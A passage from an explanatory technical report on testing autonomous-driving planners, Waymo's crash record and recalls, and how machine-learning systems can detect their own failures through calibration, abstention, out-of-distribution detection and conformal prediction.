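$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

The whole score is zero if the planner is at fault in a collision with another vehicle (NC = 0) or the car leaves the drivable area (DAC = 0). The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds synthetic views from positions the car might have reached. Its method runs the planner 13 times per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop test, and its scores correlate strongly with closed-loop results.

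Closed-loop benchmarks have questionable scoring too. The driving score in the CARLA simulator multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and, in one version, 0.70 for each instance of driving too slowly. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, while a car that finishes with only two instances of driving too slowly scores 49. A buyer should ask for the collision counts as well as the score.

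### Which tests predict driving?

Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested both ways. Among seven planners, distance from the human path had almost no relation to the closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14, and neither differs reliably from zero with so few planners. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score among eight planners. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision record in NAVSIM but ranked fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that is doubtful because they say the version of the driving score they used here reports slow driving separately.

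Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found a weaker relationship between replay metrics and the driving score across 82 variants of one CARLA driving model. The best existing metric had a correlation of 0.61, and NAVSIM's score correlated less strongly than in earlier studies. Giving more weight to errors on frames where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Their real-world tests used small robot cars, so they provide little evidence about how full-size cars would perform in traffic.

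*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compared three steering policies for openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The policy trained only on recorded drives predicted human paths in replay more accurately than the other two, but it failed once its own actions determined what came next. The two trained in simulators worked well enough for the developers to release them, and 500 users drove with them on real roads for about two months.

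Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes under the same driving policy at NVIDIA. The two agreed closely on how near the car came to other vehicles and how well it kept to the centre of its lane, with correlations above 0.9. This allows a developer to do fewer road tests. With $n$ real drives, $k$ additional simulated ones and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated average falls to a fraction

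$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

of what the real drives alone would give. At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives. The same comparison for a walking robot gave a correlation of only 0.07, so a developer has to measure the agreement for each system. Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages, while safety depends on rare events. A simulator could reproduce ordinary lane-keeping almost perfectly and still be wrong about a child running out from behind a van.

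### Searching for rare failures

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million kilometres, a developer needs about three million kilometres of ordinary driving without a failure. Developers can instead simulate dangerous situations and correct for how rare they are. Suppose another driver cuts in less than ten metres ahead in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 20 of 1,000 simulations of this event. The estimated crash rate from such cut-ins is $0.02\times0.0001$, or two per million encounters. A thousand random encounters would probably not have included one such cut-in. The estimate's accuracy depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which has to come from road data.

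Developers can write dangerous scenes by hand or generate them from recordings. NeuroNCAP reconstructs real scenes from the nuScenes dataset and adds a vehicle that approaches from the front or side or stops in the car's path. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses 20 of these scenes to test responses to sudden hazards. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into collision courses and pairs each with a manoeuvre that avoids the crash, so the scenes can be used for training as well as testing. Without a check that each crash is avoidable, a search for dangerous scenes could fill a test suite with crashes that no driver could have prevented.

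Testers can also search for the most probable way to make the car fail. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues described in 2020, a learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other road users. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. This produces a list of plausible failures to fix, but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

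### A formal rule for keeping distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets rules for the planner and proves that cars that follow them do not collide. The first rule is "Do not hit someone from behind." Researchers at Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that a car that prepared for every conceivable action by others could never leave the parking lot, so RSS assumes only reasonable worst cases.

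Suppose the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the lead car at $v_f$. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a$, and after that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the lead car's, or zero if that is negative:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

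With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s², this is

$$10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40\text{ metres}$$

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rear car may drive as it likes within its limits as long as the gap is larger than the minimum safe distance. Once the gap is too small, the car must brake, which RSS calls the "proper response".

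*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the result as a mathematical theorem that obeying the rules guarantees no collision occurs. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that this guarantee requires other road users to obey constraints too. The numbers used to calculate the safe gap must also be right. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the car needs a gap of about 59 metres, so the calculated 40 metres is no longer safe.

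The guarantee also lapses if perception misses the lead car, because the planner then has no gap to check. Suppose the rear car is exactly 40.4 metres behind when the lead car brakes, but the detector finds the lead car one second late. By then the rear car has used 20 metres of its margin. If it now brakes at the minimum rate the rule requires, it hits the stationary lead car at about 13 m/s, or 45 km/h. The planner has followed its rule throughout, given the information it had, but the proof assumes that this information is correct, as do the proofs for the verified collision-avoidance networks.

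One response is to use several perception systems that seldom fail together. The 2017 proposal recommends this, and limits the requirement to misses that would make a dangerous situation appear safe. If a camera system and a lidar system each independently miss the lead car in one of every 10,000 encounters, both miss it in one of every 100 million. But the errors are often not independent, since heavy snow or fog can degrade both sensors at once. The fused detectors described above do not provide this protection, because a single network combines both inputs and losing one input can disable it.

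Another response is to slow down when detection range is short. If the detector is reliable only up to 50 metres, the same formula with a stationary obstacle limits the speed to about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h. This handles a known limit, such as fog, but not an unexpected miss at 30 metres on a clear day. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes that perception should report its uncertainty, so that the planner can act cautiously when an object might be present. That helps if the detector is unsure about the lead car, but not if it is confident that no car is there, because the planner then gets no signal to brake.

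## What do road records show about driverless cars?

The best records come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its driverless cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The records cover enough driving to compare ordinary crashes and injuries, but barely enough to compare deaths. They also leave out dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

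Suppose a fleet's true death rate is $r$ per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, the fleet has to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-rm}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3.0}{r}$$

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that driverless cars have a lower rate would take about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death. Even a fleet twice as safe as the 2013 average would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

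Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they can show much sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. On city streets, human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so two million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is safer. A fleet can also be shown to be safer even with some injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 74 in 50 million miles, so a fleet that has only 14 is clearly doing better. Over the same distance, human drivers would have only about one fatal crash, and a fleet no safer than them would have a one in three chance of having none.

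### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. This rule, the Standing General Order, at first covered any physical contact, so the reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment in June 2025 set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. The order has never required companies to report mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone.

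Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used it to calculate a crash rate in five steps. They did this work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

1. They merged 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, into 977 separate incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two more without a usable description. This left 736.
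3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. A deployed airbag always counted. A complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.
4. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of the 89 there was no human driver in the car.
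5. They divided the 64 crashes by Waymo's 49.957 million driverless miles. For comparison, they took about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, here 8, which gives an approximate 95% interval of

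$$\frac{64\pm1.96\times8}{49.957}=1.28\pm0.31$$

or 0.97 to 1.60 crashes per million miles. With a slightly different formula, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 25% to 40% of the human rate. Both intervals allow only for chance, not for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
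| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco the interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.3, so the advantage there is probably real but could be very small. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, but the mix of cities does not explain the overall result. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

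Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, although chance could explain that difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is slightly above the human rate but too few to support any conclusion.

### Later figures and other companies

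By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both rely on Waymo's mileage.

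The total is almost exactly the distance in the calculation above, but that alone does not show that Waymo has passed the test for deaths. The test requires that nobody died in those miles, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. The test's 2013 benchmark also covers all American roads, including rural ones where Waymo does not operate.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other companies because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The 159 crashes include 50 by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and 10 by Zoox. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell whether 10 crashes is a good record or a terrible one. California does collect test mileage, and an analysis for the California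 State Assembly puts driverless testing at about 4.2 million miles in the year to November 2025. At the human crash rate, all the companies together would have only about 17 crashes over that distance.

The lack of published mileage also prevents any comparison with Tesla. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, Tesla's robotaxi service still used human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Its crashes would reflect both the software and the person supervising it, so they would not give a driverless crash rate even if Tesla published the miles. Waymo's results are not evidence about Tesla's cars, which use different software and sensors.

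### Is the comparison fair?

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are missing from police records. Waymo, however, had to report even scrapes. Counting all 372 of its driverless incidents would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less often therefore depends on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to exclude.

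That judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and 139 of those would have to count for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. They conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. But they rejected so many crashes that these percentages imply about 180 with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the percentages also hold for driverless Waymo cars, 83 crashes would count instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%.

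Restricting the comparison to injury crashes reduces the reporting problem but creates another, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. If crashes of empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, and every crash of unknown severity had involved an injury, for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury rate would be about 65% below the human rate. Having nobody in the car to be hurt still benefits public health, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that other people have more crashes.

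A second objection is that Waymo's cars drive in easier places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. In the Bay Area, Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco, while the human figures also cover Oakland and the suburbs. If dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs, that comparison is unfair to Waymo. Settling this would require data on mileage by road type and time of day, which neither Waymo nor the government publishes.

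The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A car that beats it improves public safety, but may still drive worse than an attentive person in a particular situation. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a crash in Santa Monica where that comparison matters. In January, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, causing minor injuries.

Waymo's software changes while the miles are being counted, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the present system, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua. The advantage has at least lasted through many versions. A study published in 2017 put the crash rate of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, 64% below that of human drivers, and one published in 2024 put Waymo's 55% below. But an average over many versions can hide a fault in one of them.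 If a fault lasted nine weeks in a fleet driving two million miles a week, it would affect 18 million miles. Even if it doubled the crash rate over those miles, the average over 270 million miles would rise by less than 7%.

The places and vehicles also change. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a new Waymo vehicle, the Ojai, and service in new parts of the state. Waymo enlarged its service areas again in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The IIHS figures end in 2024, so they cover an earlier fleet and a different set of roads.

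When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person at a remote centre. The crash record therefore measures the cars and their remote staff together. That is the right measure for a passenger who wants to know how safe the service is, but a poor guide to how the software would do without help, with fewer staff per car, or with less careful staff. The federal data also do not distinguish remote workers who steer a car from those who answer a question.

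### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. One was an older feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a change, released on 20 August, to how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved the car on. The older feature had not caused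 this before the release.

Waymo installed a software fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall of this kind means a formal notice to the regulator and a software update. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations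 by Waymo cars, according to Education Week (2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the school bus incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

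The agency's statement shows that the problem continued after the correction, but the correction may still have reduced it. Suppose the cars passed two stopped buses a week for nine weeks before the correction and one every two weeks for 40 school weeks afterwards. There would be 18 incidents before the correction and 20 after it, even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. Judging the correction requires the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

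### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had recently added freeways to its cars' operational design domain (ODD), and within months the cars were driving into road works there. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

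Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, its cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

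On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it continued to test with specialists behind the wheel. The order stands until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

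Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two further recalls later that month. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be the whole driverless fleet. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the notice. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final correction for that fault by the end of November, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. It had also relied on an interim remedy in the spring, when it recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars may drive, works immediately but leaves the fault in the software.

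### Verifying a fix

None of the reported school-bus or closed-lane violations ended in a collision, so they don't count toward a crash rate. A fleet can have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that protects children or road workers. It may break that rule less often than people do, as the five other drivers in Austin suggest. But nobody has published the share of stopped buses that Waymo cars and human drivers each pass.

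The mileage formula also applies to testing whether a fix worked, with encounters in place of miles. If cars wrongly pass one in every 1,000 stopped school buses, it takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure after the fix to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Showing a tenfold improvement takes about 30,000. Miles driven without encountering a stopped school bus don't count toward either total.

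Simulation can quickly supply thousands of encounters, but only of the kinds that engineers think to simulate. The school-bus correction passed Waymo's validation before the company installed it. That validation may have been right about the fault the correction addressed, in which the software moved a car out of a bus's way. But the January violation came from a remote assistant's wrong answer. A test of the requirement that the car stay put until the bus retracts its stop arm would have to include the assistant.

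Encounters are also less independent than the formula assumes, because every car runs much the same software. Seven cars made a similar mistake on 18 May, and a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. Three thousand encounters without a mistake at the same few bus stops are therefore weaker evidence than 3,000 at different ones. Shared software also lets a company update its whole fleet quickly, whereas nobody can correct all human drivers at once. Waymo updated all its cars for school buses in 12 days.

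An outside researcher checking such a correction would need to know how many stopped buses or closed lanes the cars met before and after it, and how often the cars failed. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report either number.

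## How can a system in use detect that it is failing?

A system in use can detect possible failures by checking for low confidence, unfamiliar inputs and changes in its inputs over time. These signs are indirect, because the correct answer is rarely available when the system produces its output. For example, a speech recogniser that writes "fifteen" for "fifty" returns an ordinary transcript with no error message.

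Engineers call a failure that produces no visible error a silent failure. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with machine learning in production. Silent failure was the most common choice, picked by 19. When asked how they find out that a model is not working, 19 mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. The sample is small. User feedback is also unreliable when users cannot judge the output, as with a translation from a language they do not read.

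### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers attach a probability to each label, and a language model can state one in words. A system is calibrated if this confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

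$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 600 pictures with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right, and labels 400 with confidence 0.6 and gets 70% right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 10%. The classifier's mean confidence, 78%, is close to its accuracy, 76%, because its underconfidence on the second group offsets most of its overconfidence on the first.

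A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its ECE is near zero, but its confidence cannot be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Earlier research found that image classifiers were overconfident, and more so after a shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident, and less so after a shift. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures because it was right more often than its confidence suggested. On ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older ones rose by 1.6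 to 5.1. The shift lowered the newer networks' accuracy more than their confidence, which cancelled part of their underconfidence without making their confidence any better at identifying errors.

Recalibration is risky when the inputs may shift. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. It cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.4% to 1.6% on ordinary pictures. For EVA, another newer network, it raised ECE by 3.4 percentage points under the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, probably because it had removed underconfidence that would have offset the overconfidence caused by the shift.

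Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and wildlife photographs. Averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained network both improved calibration, whether or not the data had shifted. Other remedies that helped under shift often made calibration worse on familiar data. A developer also cannot choose a remedy by testing on familiar data alone. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on retinal photographs, and for most models the ranking on familiar data did not predict the ranking on data from elsewhere.

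Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. A model that is well calibrated on today's questions may therefore become overconfident if users start asking harder ones.

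Some newer models show the same weakness. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on 102 chart-reading questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but only 84.3% of its answers were right, so stated confidence did not show which model was more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Five scored worse than random guessing among four options with a constant stated confidence of 25%.

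One remedy is to test how stable a model's answer is. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading remarks to the prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and reduces the reported confidence if the model's answer is unstable. This lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7% on seven classification tasks, but it requires several extra runs per question.

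### Declining to answer

A system can also use confidence to decide which questions to pass to a person. To test this, a tester ranks a set of questions by the system's confidence and has it answer only those with the highest confidence. The share it answers is called the coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered questions against the coverage. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 1,000 questions, but only 70 of those errors are among its 700 most confident answers. At 70% coverage, its error rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the 300 questions it passes on include the 130 it would have gotten wrong.

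The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Grimbly compared seven open models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep their error rates at or below their English levels, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%. Recalibration reduced ECE in the African languages from 43% to about 5% but left coverage unchanged, because it changed the confidence values but not their order.

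When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the AUROC gap between English and African languages almost disappeared. The gap therefore does not prove that the models are worse at detecting their own errors in African languages. Whatever the cause, a threshold chosen in English gives the owner of a health information service no assurance about the error rate in Hausa.

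### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A skin classifier that receives a photograph of a carpet still assigns it one of its labels. A detector of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs gives each input a score and rejects those that score too low. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The other usual metric, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Its full name, the false-positive or false-alarm rate at 95% detection, is confusing because a "false alarm" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector fails to reject.

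How well a detector works depends heavily on how unfamiliar the inputs are. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an FPR95 of 16.5% for a detector called SCALE on pictures very different from ImageNet's, and 59.8% on more similar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) made a harder test from 655 photographs in ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 categories, such as a small fish labelled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector they tested had an FPR95 below 51%.

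Published scores can also be too high because developers fit some detectors to examples of unfamiliar pictures. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a simple linear detector to such examples. On new pictures from the same outside collections, its AUROC was 98.9% for ImageNet classifiers and 94.5% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. On collections it had not seen, these figures fell to 91.7% and 74.7%, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. For CIFAR-100, a score that used no unfamiliar examples did better than the fitted detector, reaching 80.8%.

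A detector can work well after a mild shift and fail after a stronger one. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for CLIP's errors. It models the spread of each category's training pictures in CLIP's embeddings, and flags a label as unreliable if the new picture lies far from that category's training pictures. The table compares its AUROC with that of the simplest alternative, CLIP's highest probability.

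| Test pictures | Detector of Lin and colleagues | CLIP's highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (mild shift) | 86.2% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-A (strong shift) | 68.8% | 76.1% |

The detector uses training pictures to define what is typical, and ImageNet-A consists of atypical pictures. An owner who had tested the detector only on ImageNetV2 would have chosen it over a simpler method that works better on the hardest pictures.

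Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should reject. Some hold that a classifier should handle any new style of picture, and that a detector should flag only objects outside the classifier's categories. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that a change in the picture, such as mud on the lens, can make the task impossible even when the categories stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier's internal features cannot reliably recognise new categories. Lin and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by counting how many of the classifier's errors a detector catches.

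### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct label. For a classifier and a target error rate of 10%, it works as follows.

1. Collect 999 labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Give each a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
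3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold $q$. In general, for $n$ examples and a target error rate $\alpha$, the rank is $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, here $1{,}000\times0.9$.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $q$.

If $q$ is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A clear picture with a 95% probability for "cat" gives the set {cat}. A blurred one with 50% for "cat", 35% for "fox" and 10% for "dog" gives {cat, fox}. The system's owner can accept the prediction when the set has a single label and send all other cases to a person.

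The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 examples and the new one is equally likely. The score of the new input's correct label is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at most $q$ if its rank is 900 or lower, and the probability of that is 90%. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one produces large sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so coverage could be far lower for a rare disease.

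A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. Suppose the 999 examples are daytime pictures, and at night the correct label scores above 0.85 in 30% of cases instead of 10%. The night-time sets then contain the correct label only 70% of the time, although the stated rate is still 90%. Each proposed repair needs information that the system's owner may not have.

| Repair | What the owner needs to know |
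|---|---|
| Weight each calibration example by $Q(x)/P(x)$ | How likely each input is in the new setting compared with the old |
| Weight each example by $Q(y)/P(y)$ | The new frequency of each correct label |
| Use separate thresholds, such as for day and night | The group of each input, with labelled examples from every group |
| Aim for a lower error rate | A limit on how far the distribution of scores can move |
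| Adjust the target after each prediction | The correct answer, soon after each prediction |

The first two repairs are the corrections for covariate shift and label shift from the opening section. They rest on different assumptions, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out, so the owner also has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

For the last repair, Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021. If $\alpha_t$ is the error rate the system aims for at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

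$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers the next target by 0.009, which makes the sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% under any shift. The method has to know whether each prediction missed, so it suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand but not a translation that nobody will check.

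### Estimating accuracy without labels

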